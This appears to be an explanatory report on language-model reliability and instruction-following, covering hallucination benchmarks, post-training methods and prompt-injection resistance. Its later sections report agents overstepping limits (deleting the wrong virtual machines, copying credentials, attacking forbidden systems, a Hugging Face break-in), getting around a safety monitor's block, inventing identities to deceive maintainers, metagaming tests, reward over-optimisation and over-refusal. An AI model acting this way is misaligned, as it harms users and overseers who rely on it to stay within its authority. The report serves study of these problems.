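AA-Omniscience also makes models look less reliable than they are in ordinary use. Jackson and colleagues removed questions that were too easy for leading models, and the models can't look anything up during the test. The researchers used GPT-5 to write the questions, which they acknowledge could affect how OpenAI's models score. The benchmark is useful for comparing how models handle hard questions, but it doesn't measure how often they make mistakes in an average conversation.

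### Knowledge and guessing since 2025

Jackson and colleagues found that hallucination rates did not reliably fall as models got larger. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort answered 39% of questions correctly. Its hallucination rate, the share of the remaining questions that it answered wrongly, was 81%, so it gave about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly, but its hallucination rate was 26%, so it gave about 22 wrong answers per 100 and had the better index score.

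Comparisons among models of known size were also mixed. Meta's older Llama 3.1 405B scored higher on the index than Moonshot's larger Kimi K2 models because it guessed less. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B V2, with 9 billion parameters, beat some larger models.

A model's knowledge and its tendency to guess can change independently, as Google's successive Gemini models show. Gemini 3 Pro was 14 points more accurate than Grok 4, the previous leader, but The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that its hallucination rate was 88%, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate fell to 50% while accuracy barely changed, from 56% to 55% on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard.

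Anthropic's newer models, by contrast, guessed more often. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher on the index than Opus 4.8, even though its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. Its accuracy must have risen enough to outweigh the extra guessing. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%), but that when it didn't get a question right, it more often gave a wrong answer instead of declining (72.6% against 63.6%). Per 100 questions, it gave nearly two more right answers and nearly two more wrong ones, so its index score did not change.

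A model that knows very little can also have a low hallucination rate. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the leaderboard, 1%, but it is a tiny model and is unlikely to have known many of the answers. A model that abstained on every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and an index score of zero. That score would have ranked fourth out of 36 models in the original 2025 comparison, because most of the others guessed so often.

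In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the latest results aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the revised test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score (the new name for the index) of 67. It therefore answered about 12 questions in 100 wrongly and got another 9 partly right or abstained. It gives few false answers mainly because it answers so many questions correctly, since it still gave wrong answers to more than half of the questions it didn't get right.

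Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, by contrast, have hallucination rates of only 4%. When they don't have the right answer, they almost always abstain or give a partly correct one. So a developer can nearly eliminate wrong guesses on this test, but these rates don't measure how often the models abstain when they could have answered correctly.

### An earlier warning about larger models

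Before most of these models existed, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues reported in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024) that models were becoming less likely to abstain as they advanced. Their study compared older and newer models from several families, including OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and BLOOM, an open model from an international research project. The questions ranged from easy to hard and covered subjects such as addition, anagrams, geography and science. The researchers examined whether models had difficulty with the same questions as people, how often the models avoided answering, and whether rewording a question changed the result.

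Questions that people found easy were generally easy for the models too. But Zhou and colleagues found no level of difficulty at which users could trust the models completely. Larger models with more training to follow instructions avoided fewer questions and gave more wrong answers, including on some easy questions. That is a problem for users who assume that a model that can solve a hard problem won't fail at a simple one.

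The newer models were usually both larger and more heavily post-trained, so the finding doesn't show that size itself causes guessing. Either change could have made them more willing to answer. Avoiding a question is not always a sign of caution, since a base model may just fail to answer. Training it to respond will produce more right answers as well as more wrong ones, and the user may be better off overall.

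Among newer models, GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had extensive knowledge and rarely abstained, much as the 2024 results would suggest. But GPT-6 Astra and the Gemini 4 models abstain far more often than their developers' earlier models did. So more capable models don't necessarily guess more; it depends on how their developers train them.

The warning about easy questions is harder to check, because AA-Omniscience leaves them out. DeepSeek-V3 failed to count the Ds in its own name, which suggests that the problem still existed in 2025. R1 answered the same question correctly, which suggests that reasoning can fix some of these mistakes. These results don't show how often current models fail on questions that users wouldn't think to check.

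## Which training methods make a model follow instructions?

Developers combine several methods, each for a different kind of failure. Training on example answers teaches a model to respond to requests, and training on human preferences teaches it which responses people want. Later methods teach it whose instructions take priority, how to meet exact requirements, and when to ask before acting. Most need more data about how the model should behave. None strictly needs a larger model, although some work only if the model can already apply written rules.

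### Example answers

The simplest way to make a base model respond to requests is to fine-tune it on prompts paired with good answers written by people. The training signal is the same as in pre-training.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on human-written answers to make InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors answered about 13,000 prompts, some of which came from users of OpenAI's service for developers and the rest from the contractors themselves. This dataset was much smaller than the pre-training data, but labellers preferred the fine-tuned model's responses to GPT-3's, even when GPT-3 had a carefully designed prompt with examples.

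The choice of examples mattered more than their number. OpenAI also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. Both versions did slightly worse than the one trained on 13,000 prompts. The public collections consisted largely of tasks that are easy to score, such as classification and question answering. Those two made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

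Supervised fine-tuning needs examples of the desired behaviour, but not a larger model. Its weakness is that the model learns to imitate the examples. Training can penalise a harmless synonym as heavily as a wrong date, because it measures only how much probability the model assigns to the example's words.

### Human preferences

RLHF adds information about which responses are better. OpenAI's labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking four responses produces six pairs, and ranking nine produces 36. OpenAI used the pairs to train the reward model. For one pair, the loss is:

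loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the response the labeller preferred, y_l is the other response, and r is the reward model's score. The S-shaped function σ converts the difference between the two scores into the probability that a person would prefer y_w. When a labeller ranked several responses, OpenAI averaged the loss over all the pairs.

Suppose a user asks for a two-sentence summary. Response A has two sentences and response B has five, and the labeller prefers A. An untrained reward model might give A a score of 0.5 and B a score of 1.0. The difference is −0.5, which σ converts into a 38% chance that the labeller prefers A, and the loss is 0.97. After training, the scores might be 2.0 for A and 0.5 for B. The predicted chance rises to 82%, and the loss falls to 0.20. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to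 both would not change it.

In the next stage, the model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. The full objective, which training tries to maximise, is:

E[r(x, y) − β log(π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x))] + γ E[log π_RL(z)]

E means an average. π_RL(y|x) is the probability of response y to prompt x under the model in training, and π_SFT(y|x) is its probability under the starting model, which was fine-tuned on example answers. If training has made a response more likely, the ratio π_RL/π_SFT is above 1 and its logarithm is positive, so the objective subtracts a penalty, scaled by β. In the last term, z is a passage of pre-training text, and γ sets how much weight the objective gives to still predicting such text well.

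For example, suppose β is 0.2. One response has a reward of 3.0 but is 1,000 times more likely than under the starting model. Its penalty is 0.2 × ln(1,000), or 1.38, which leaves 1.62. Another response has a reward of 2.0 but is just twice as likely as under the starting model. Its penalty is 0.14, which leaves 1.86, so it scores higher on the objective despite its lower reward.

The penalty limits over-optimisation, which happens because the reward model only estimates what people want. In Ouyang and colleagues' tests, reward models predicted the preferences of labellers whose data they had not trained on about 70% of the time. This is close to the rate at which labellers agreed with one another, about 73%, but it still leaves many errors that the trained model can exploit. For instance, if a reward model has learned that people like detail, the trained model may start padding its answers,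 which raises its score but makes the answers worse. Developers can also reduce the problem by collecting comparisons of the newer model's responses and retraining the reward model.

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers preferred responses from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the models were the same size, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples. InstructGPT also followed explicit limits, such as a maximum number of paragraphs, more often. On tasks where it had to rely on material in the prompt, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

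OpenAI compared a small model trained with RLHF to a large one trained without it, so the small model's win shows how poorly pre-training had prepared GPT-3 to follow instructions. Among models that have all had RLHF, a larger one may still be better.

RLHF needs preference data, and some of the behavior it trains carries over to new kinds of request. More than 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English, yet the model sometimes followed instructions in other languages. But it still gave long, hedging answers to simple questions and accepted false premises in questions. RLHF also lowered its scores on some public benchmarks, so OpenAI added the pre-training term to the objective.

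### Written rubrics

OpenAI found that RLHF could leave GPT-4 too willing to answer harmful requests and too cautious about harmless ones, partly because the instructions to labellers had not covered every case. OpenAI therefore added rule-based reward models, which apply written rules directly.

Each of these is a copy of GPT-4 acting as a classifier. It receives a response, a rubric written by people and sometimes the prompt. OpenAI's example rubric has four categories: a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in an undesired style (such as a rambling one), a response with disallowed content, and a safe response that does not refuse. The reward depends on the prompt as well as the category. GPT-4 earned a reward for refusing requests for harmful content and for not refusing prompts from a separate set that OpenAI knew to be safe.

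This method needs a classifier that can apply the rubric correctly, and prompts for which the developer already knows whether the model should help. It does not need a larger model or many new human ratings. When a policy changes, the developer can rewrite the rubric instead of asking labellers for thousands of new comparisons.

The training can still go wrong if the rubric omits a case or the classifier misreads a response. GPT-4 also remained vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's rules. OpenAI introduced the rubrics alongside other safety training, so it is unclear how much of GPT-4's 82% reduction in responses to disallowed requests came from the rubrics.

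### Conflicting instructions

A model that obeys every instruction it reads is easy to misuse. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes following an instruction from deciding which of two conflicting instructions to follow, and the second skill needs its own training.

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued that models were giving text from strangers the same priority as the developer's system message. To correct this, they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of example. For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces and placed these at different levels of priority. The model learned to respond as it would to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, it learned to respond as if it had never seen the lower-priority one. For example, if the system message asks for a translation into Spanish and the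 user's text contains a command, the model should translate the command instead of obeying it.

The training improved resistance to attacks by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training data, including jailbreaks. Explaining the hierarchy in a system message, without the training, was much less effective. The trained model's typical failure was over-refusal, as it sometimes rejected harmless requests that looked like attacks.

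OpenAI's newer version has four levels of priority: its own system-level instructions, the developer's, the user's, and text from tools such as web search. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the correct behaviour as a process of elimination:

B_i = B_(i−1) ∩ C_i if any responses remain, and otherwise B_(i−1)

The model applies instructions in order of priority. At each step, it starts with the responses that higher-priority instructions allow and keeps those that also satisfy the next instruction. If there are none, it ignores that instruction. In an example from OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), a developer tells a maths tutor not to give away answers, and the user asks for just the answer. No response satisfies both, so the tutor follows the developer's instruction. If the user had asked for help in French, the tutor could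 have followed both instructions.

Guo and colleagues designed the training to address three problems. A model may fail a test because the task is hard, even if it ranks the instructions correctly, so they used simple tasks such as answering only "yes" or "no". AI judges make mistakes that a model can learn to exploit, so they checked each response with a short program. Finally, a model can avoid giving away secrets by refusing every question about passwords, so in some tasks the instructions said the password was not confidential, and a model that refused to reveal it failed.

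Another AI model wrote the attacks, tested each one on the current version of the model in training, and revised it based on the result. As the model improved, the attacks became harder. The table shows results for GPT-5 Mini, a small version of GPT-5, before and after this training.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 16 tests of conflicting instructions | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Conflicts between system and developer instructions | 86% | 86% |
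| OpenAI's internal prompt-injection test | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public security test | 88% | 91% |
| Tasks on which paid human attackers succeeded (lower is better) | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Chat responses that beat those of OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |

The model stayed the same size, so the improvement came entirely from the extra training. The most realistic evidence comes from the human attackers. OpenAI recruited 127 people and usually offered a $510 bonus for each combination of model and task type, shared among those who succeeded. Their success rate fell after the training, even though they made an average of 52 attempts per task on the trained model and 33 on the original. The training also slightly reduced the quality of ordinary chat.

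Guo and colleagues also trained a version without the tasks that penalized unnecessary refusals. This version would have scored slightly better on a benchmark that counted only successful attacks, because its average resistance to attacks rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but its score for helpfulness on safety-related conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

OpenAI has since expanded the approach. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that trained against a group of defending models and then supplied attacks for training GPT-5.6. By September 2026, OpenAI's own test showed GPT-6 Astra resisting 99.99% of user attempts to override higher-priority instructions. Attacks hidden in outside content succeeded more often. The security firm Gray Swan estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 such attempts would work in a given scenario.

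*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) points out that text from a tool can be either information or an instruction, depending on the task. Suppose an e-mail asks for a copy of a project plan. If the user wants a summary of the inbox, the model should report the request. If the user has asked it to deal with incoming requests, it should consider sending the plan, unless the developer has forbidden that. A model that ignores every instruction in an e-mail is safe but not very useful as an assistant.

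*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that a model can internally give too much weight to a user's request, so that it outweighs the system message. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a few fixed levels of priority aren't enough for agents that take instructions from many sources, and proposes giving each instruction a numbered priority.

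### Requirements that a program can check

Some instructions have a clear test of success. A program can count words, look for a required phrase or check that a response contains no capital letters. Developers can therefore use reinforcement learning without needing people or a reward model to score each response.

In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) trained small open models to meet requirements that a program could check. They added up to six of these requirements to ordinary prompts and had the model write several responses to each prompt. The program gave a reward for each requirement a response met, and training made responses with above-average rewards more likely. Most experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts, and a run took about a day on eight GPUs.

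The table shows results for Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on example answers and preferences. IFEval tests 25 types of requirement that were also in the training data. IFBench tests 58 new types, and AlpacaEval 2 measures general response quality.

| Version of Tülu 3 | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
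| After training with program checks | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| After training with program checks and a preference reward | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

IFBench is the better test of instruction following, because a model can do well on IFEval by practising the same requirements. The 19-point gain on IFBench shows that some of the skill transferred to new requirements, though the model still failed more than half the test. The best models in the study, with only 7 or 8 billion parameters, followed such instructions more precisely than most leading models of the time. The method requires suitable prompts and programs that check the responses, but not a larger model.

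Its typical failure is extreme over-optimisation. In one example, the model had to work out how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, in an answer with certain keywords, highlighted sections and at least 972 words. The trained model repeated the keywords in bold type without attempting to solve the problem, and the program could not detect this.

Pyatkin and colleagues reduced this problem by also scoring responses with an ordinary reward model. A response that met at least one requirement gained an extra point if this score was above a threshold and lost half a point if it was lower. For a prompt with one requirement worth one point, a useful response that met it would earn 2 points, while a list of keywords that met it would earn 0.5. General quality recovered almost completely, but most of the gain on IFBench disappeared. The researchers also changed other training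 settings, so the new reward may not explain the whole drop.

The same checks can also be used in preference training, where the model learns from pairs in which one response meets all the requirements and the other does not. A model trained this way scored 79.7 on IFEval, compared with 89.7 for reinforcement learning on the same prompts, but the gap on IFBench was only about one point. Good pairs were hard to find because the five models that supplied the responses met every requirement only 6% to 26% of the time. Reinforcement learning can also use prompts for which nobody has a correct response yet.

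Many real instructions, such as "sound friendly", can't be checked by a simple program. *VerIF* (2025) uses code to check length, format and keywords, and a language model to judge everything else. This covers more of what users ask for, but it brings back the risk that the model being trained will learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

### Reasoning about written policies

Reasoning models can work through the rules that apply to a request before they answer. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave, and the company trained GPT-6 Astra on a large, varied set of examples that apply the document to realistic situations. OpenAI also used reinforcement learning, and penalised cheating and unauthorised actions when they came up in other tasks.

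A developer can then change some of the model's behaviour by editing a written policy. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to follow a confirmation policy, which specifies when the model must ask for the user's approval while operating a computer. Developers can use OpenAI's standard policy or write their own. For GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI tested the models in simulated workplace software, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. The table shows how often the models caused a harmful result, such as an unauthorised purchase or a leak of private data.

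| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Each row compares the same model with and without the written policy, so the difference comes from the policy and the model's ability to follow it. With the policy, Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra had less to gain because its training had already made it more careful. Sol is the flagship of the GPT-5.6 family, but the cheaper Terra caused fewer harmful results both with and without the policy.

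Training a model to rank instructions also helps it follow written policies. When Guo and colleagues put a safety policy in the system message, this extra training reduced GPT-5 Mini's rate of unsafe behaviour from 6.6% to 0.7%.

In Pyatkin and colleagues' experiments, models that reasoned before answering did better on unfamiliar requirements. A version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 trained to reason scored 53.7 on IFBench, compared with 45.9 for one that answered directly. However, the reasoning version started from a base model and the other from a model that had already been post-trained, so the comparison doesn't show how much the reasoning itself contributed.

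A model can also reach the wrong conclusion through reasoning. OpenAI attributes most misaligned behaviour in coding to the model's eagerness to finish the task and to its reading the user's instructions too permissively. Its models also sometimes reason about how they will be graded on a test instead of about the task, which OpenAI calls metagaming. Training a model to apply policies requires many examples and a fairly capable model, but adding a new policy afterwards requires neither.

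### Constrained decoding

A developer can also guarantee a format without any training, by using constrained decoding. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. A separate program works out which tokens the required format allows and sets the probability of all the others to zero, so the model can only write an allowed token.

Suppose a form requires a customer's age as a whole number. The model gives a probability of 50% to "unknown", 30% to "42" and 20% to "37". The program rules out "unknown" because it is not a number, and rescales the others to 60% and 40%. The model then writes a valid number, even though its most likely response was "unknown".

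The output therefore has the correct form but may contain false information. A format can include an option for missing information, which would have solved the problem here. Strict formats may also make models reason less well, as they did in earlier research cited by Pyatkin and colleagues. A developer can reduce this risk by letting the model reason freely first and applying the format only to the final answer.

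Constrained decoding does not require a larger model or data about behaviour. It works only for rules that a program can enforce one token at a time, such as the structure of a form or a list of permitted answers. It cannot make a summary accurate or a tone friendly. A response may also reach its length limit before the form is complete.

### Which parts of controllability improve

| Method | What it mainly improves |
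|---|---|
| Example answers | Responding to the request in the expected form |
| RLHF | Following general instructions, and matching unstated preferences such as tone |
| Written rubrics | Keeping to the developer's content rules without refusing permitted requests |
| Instruction-hierarchy training | Choosing between conflicting instructions |
| Program-checked training | Meeting exact requirements for length, wording and format |
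| Reasoning about policies | Staying within the scope of a request, and asking before risky actions |
| Constrained decoding | Format only |

None of these methods focuses on keeping to an instruction throughout a long conversation. The closest evidence comes from Pyatkin and colleagues, who tested whether a model could rewrite its previous answer to meet a new requirement. Training a Qwen2.5 model only on these follow-up requests raised its IFBench score on single messages from 31.3 to 34.7, while training it on single messages raised the score to 45.9. Training on both gave the best results, with 54.8 on single messages and 72.9 on follow-ups. But those conversations had only three messages, and an agent working for hours may have to follow a limit that the user set hundreds of messages earlier.

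## Has instruction-following kept improving from GPT-4 to GPT-6?

Some parts of instruction-following have kept improving. Models now meet explicit requirements about format and wording far more often than GPT-4 did, and OpenAI's models have become steadily better at resisting instructions that third parties plant in web pages and tool results. Models have also become better at keeping track of what a user said earlier in a conversation, from a low starting point. Progress in staying within the scope of a request has been uneven. GPT-5.6 was worse at this than GPT-5.5, but GPT-6 Astra was much better than GPT-5.6.

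### Explicit instructions

The usual test is IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues at Google introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023). Each of its roughly 500 prompts contains one or more requirements that a program can check. Only these requirements count towards the score, so a dull or even false response can get full marks.

IFEval reports accuracy by instruction and by prompt. If a prompt requires a letter of at least 300 words that contains no commas and ends with a given phrase, a letter whose only error is a stray comma satisfies two of the three instructions but fails the prompt. Each score also has a strict and a loose version. The loose version checks the response again without its first line, its last line or its bold type, so that harmless extras, such as opening with "Sure, here is your letter", don't make an otherwise correct response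 fail.

In 2023, GPT-4 followed 83.6% of the instructions and satisfied 76.9% of the prompts under strict scoring. The next table gives figures for later models from two OpenAI announcements, *Introducing GPT-4.1 in the API* (2025) and *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* (2025). OpenAI's own hard test uses requests modelled on those of its developer customers, including instructions about what not to do and steps to carry out in order. MultiChallenge tests models in conversations.

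| Model | IFEval | OpenAI's hard test | MultiChallenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 29.2% | 39.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 87.4% | 49.1% | 46.2% |
| GPT-4.5 | 88.2% | 54.0% | 50.1% |
| o3-mini | 93.9% | 50.0% | 50.2% |
| o3 | – | 47.4% | 60.4% |
| GPT-5 | – | 64.0% | 69.6% |

IFEval was close to saturated by early 2025. It was also no longer a good guide to general skill at following instructions, because developers can train models on the types of requirement it tests, which is how the small Tülu 3 model outscored GPT-4.5.

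IFBench, whose requirements are less familiar, was harder for leading models. Pyatkin and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4.1 scored below 50% and o3 about 69%. Scores on OpenAI's hard test have generally risen, but o3 scored slightly lower than GPT-4.1, an older and cheaper model that doesn't reason before answering. GPT-5 mini scored 65.8%, a little above the full GPT-5.

Models also struggle to follow many instructions at once, partly because small failure rates add up, as they do for false claims in a long response. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz et al., 2025) tested 20 models on writing a business report that included up to 500 specified keywords. With all 500, the best model included 68%. Models tended to favour instructions near the start of the list, so the order of instructions in a long system message can matter.

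OpenAI's results tables for the GPT-6 Astra launch contain no scores for IFEval, IFBench or MultiChallenge. They mostly cover long tasks, computer use and security, where failing to follow instructions does more damage than leaving out a required keyword.

### Instructions spread over a conversation

MultiChallenge, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, tests whether a model still follows an instruction in the first message after several more messages, remembers relevant details about the user, edits a document without losing earlier changes, and stays consistent with its previous answers. No model reached 50% when Sirdeshmukh and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *MultiChallenge* (2025), so the rise from GPT-4o's 39.9% to GPT-5's 69.6% is substantial, although GPT-5 still failed about three in ten conversations.

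Those percentages depend on the judge. GPT-4o scored 39.9% with o3-mini as the judge, but 27.8% with the benchmark's original judge. This 12-point difference is larger than the gain from o3 to GPT-5, so scores are comparable only when the same judge marked them.

Laban and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of conversation in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split complete instructions for tasks such as writing code or solving a maths problem into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one message at a time. For example, the user might first ask for a function that sorts a list, then mention that the list contains dates, and then ask for the newest first. By the end, the model had the same information as if it had received everything at once.

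Performance fell by an average of 39% across 15 models and six tasks when the instructions were spread over several messages. It hardly fell when the same pieces were listed in one message, so dividing the text into pieces did not cause the drop. The models' best attempts were only about 15% worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled. The models often guessed at missing details and stuck to an early answer even after the user supplied the facts. Reasoning models such as o3 had the same problem.

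Those were 2025 models, and the newer evidence covers only part of the problem. In OpenAI's MRCR test, a model has to reproduce its response to a particular one of eight nearly identical requests in a very long conversation. For conversations of 512,000 to a million tokens, OpenAI reports a score of 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra, up from 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, Astra can also keep notes and search earlier parts of a session instead of depending on a summary. So it should lose far fewer of a user's instructions. But the models Laban and colleagues tested went wrong even though the conversations were short enough for every model to retain in full.

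### Whether reasoning makes models less obedient

Some evidence from 2025 suggests that training a model to reason at length makes it worse at following instructions. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu et al., 2025) introduced MathIF, which adds checkable requirements about length, wording or format to mathematics problems. Fu and colleagues tested 23 open reasoning models, and the best one, Qwen3-14B, satisfied every requirement in only about half of the problems.

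The researchers also compared models before and after reasoning training. Fine-tuning on long worked solutions and reinforcement learning both tended to make models better at mathematics but worse at following instructions, and the longer a model reasoned, the more likely it was to break a requirement. One explanation is that thousands of tokens of reasoning may separate the instruction from the final answer. Repeating the instruction at the end of the reasoning helped models follow it, which supports this explanation, but it also made their mathematics worse. Rewards probably matter too, because if training rewards only the correct answer, it doesn't reinforce following other instructions, such as writing the answer in lower case.

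This loss doesn't occur in all reasoning models. o3-mini beat GPT-4o on all three tests in the table, and GPT-5 beat both GPT-4.1 and o3 on the two tests for which it has scores. Pyatkin and colleagues also got better results on IFBench from models that reasoned first. MathIF tested open models whose developers had concentrated on mathematics. Developers can apparently avoid most of the loss by rewarding instruction-following during the same training.

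A related problem appeared in 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped its instructions more than GPT-5.5 had. OpenAI suspects this was partly because the model was more persistent at the highest levels of reasoning effort. System messages that urged it to keep going could make this worse. The model interpreted the wording of the request correctly but kept looking for a way to finish the task after it should have stopped.

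OpenAI would prefer its models not to be good at following instructions about their written reasoning, such as using only lower-case letters or avoiding certain words. Its staff and monitoring programs read that reasoning for signs of misconduct, and a model that can shape it on request might also be able to hide something in it, which would make the model harder to supervise. In OpenAI's tests with reasoning about 5,000 tokens long, GPT-5.4 followed such instructions 0.7% of the time, GPT-5.5 0.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 1.3%. GPT-6 Astra was significantly better still, and OpenAI has not yet found out why.

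### Instructions planted in outside text

The clearest trend is in resistance to prompt injection. OpenAI used the same two tests for several releases. The "connectors" test covers tools that link a model to other services, and the later test uses stronger attacks hidden in search results and function calls. A score of 1 means the model resisted every attack.

| Model | Connectors | Search and function calls |
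|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.649 | 0.423 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.971 | 0.568 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.998 | 0.697 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.000 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.000 | 0.910 |

On the harder test, failures fell by about a quarter from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, by 30% to GPT-5.4 and by 70% to GPT-5.6 Sol. Without a GPT-5.5 score, it is unclear how much of the last improvement came with GPT-5.6. All three GPT-5.6 models scored far higher than GPT-5.4. Terra, which is cheaper than Sol, beat it with 0.946, and Luna, the smallest, scored 0.897.

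OpenAI dropped both tests for GPT-6 Astra because recent models had saturated them. In the replacement test, an OpenAI model called GPT-Red writes the prompt injections. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23% of these attacks and Astra resisted 99.79%. OpenAI trained Astra against the same kind of attacker, so an outside test is a useful check. Gray Swan estimated the attack success rate over 15 attempts at 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

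The cheaper GPT-6 models haven't fully kept up. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October results for an updated GPT-6 Sol. The model resisted 99.99% of users' attempts to override higher-priority instructions, the same as Astra, but only 97.13% of the attacks hidden in outside content.

Small differences near 100% matter because an agent may read a lot of hostile text. If Astra faced 100 independent attacks, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 19%. At GPT-6 Sol's rate, it would be about 95%. These figures are not forecasts, because real attacks resemble one another and most web pages contain none. Even so, at these rates a developer who gives an agent access to private data still needs other protections.

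Text from other AI agents can also be an injection. In a test that OpenAI repeatedly revised to provoke bad behaviour, an agent with a browsing task came across a message board full of improper instructions, such as to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of runs. Astra posted or replied in 27% of runs but followed none of the instructions.

### Staying within the request

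In one case of overreach inside OpenAI, a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three numbered virtual machines (simulated computers that run on a server). The model couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and deleted working files. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of them might be gone. In another case, a user wanted a job kept running, and the model searched hidden folders for login credentials and copied them to another machine.

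OpenAI described the absolute rate of such behaviour as low, but Mowshowitz (2026) disagreed in *GPT-5.6: The System Card*. He read from OpenAI's chart that serious cases of the model getting around a restriction occurred in about 0.25% of coding tasks, or one in 400. OpenAI counts a case as serious if a reasonable user would probably not expect the action and would strongly object to it. Mowshowitz also pointed out that users increasingly leave agents unsupervised, although OpenAI recommends supervision on long tasks. His objection has some force, because someone who runs 20 coding tasks a day would encounter a serious case about every three weeks at that rate.

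The regression occurred only in certain situations. On a test of whether a coding agent overwrites the user's changes, OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol only slightly worse than GPT-5.5, and the two tied when the score also required completing the task. Earlier models needed extra warnings in the prompt to do well on this test, while GPT-5.6 did well without them.

In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR reported on the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

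OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in, but it still built a test of whether a model would attempt something similar. Its researchers took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises in which a model proves its success by retrieving a hidden piece of text, called a flag. They then planted a second copy of the flag in a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack. Retrieving that copy took effort, but less than solving the assigned problem. A model that stays within its authority should leave that system alone, however often it fails at the assigned problem.

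Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden system in 48% of runs, according to the launch announcement, and in 55.4% at maximum reasoning effort, according to the system card. GPT-6 Astra never attacked it, and solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI says it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions generally during training, but built no training exercises to resemble this test. The test involves only two planted systems, so the result does not show how often Astra would overstep in other work.

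Other tests suggest a real but incomplete improvement. OpenAI wrote two of them after Astra had finished training. In one, a safety monitor had just blocked the model's action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, usually by repeating nearly the same command, and Astra never did. In the other, the model met an ordinary warning, such as an "access denied" message. Sol looked for another way to do the task in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations had low stakes, but 19% is still a high rate for a model that is supposed to stop.

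Newer models from both OpenAI and Anthropic failed less often on OpenAI's set of computer tasks designed to provoke harmful mistakes. The failure rate fell from 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.4% for Astra, and from 18.3% for Claude Fable 5 to 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI chose the tasks and ran the comparison, so the results may favour its own model.

OpenAI reports a less reassuring result from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated all the tools, so no real systems or people were at risk. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond the exercise and attacked outside software projects, sometimes inventing identities to deceive their maintainers. When the instructions explicitly ruled out internet access, this happened in only 2 of 500 runs.

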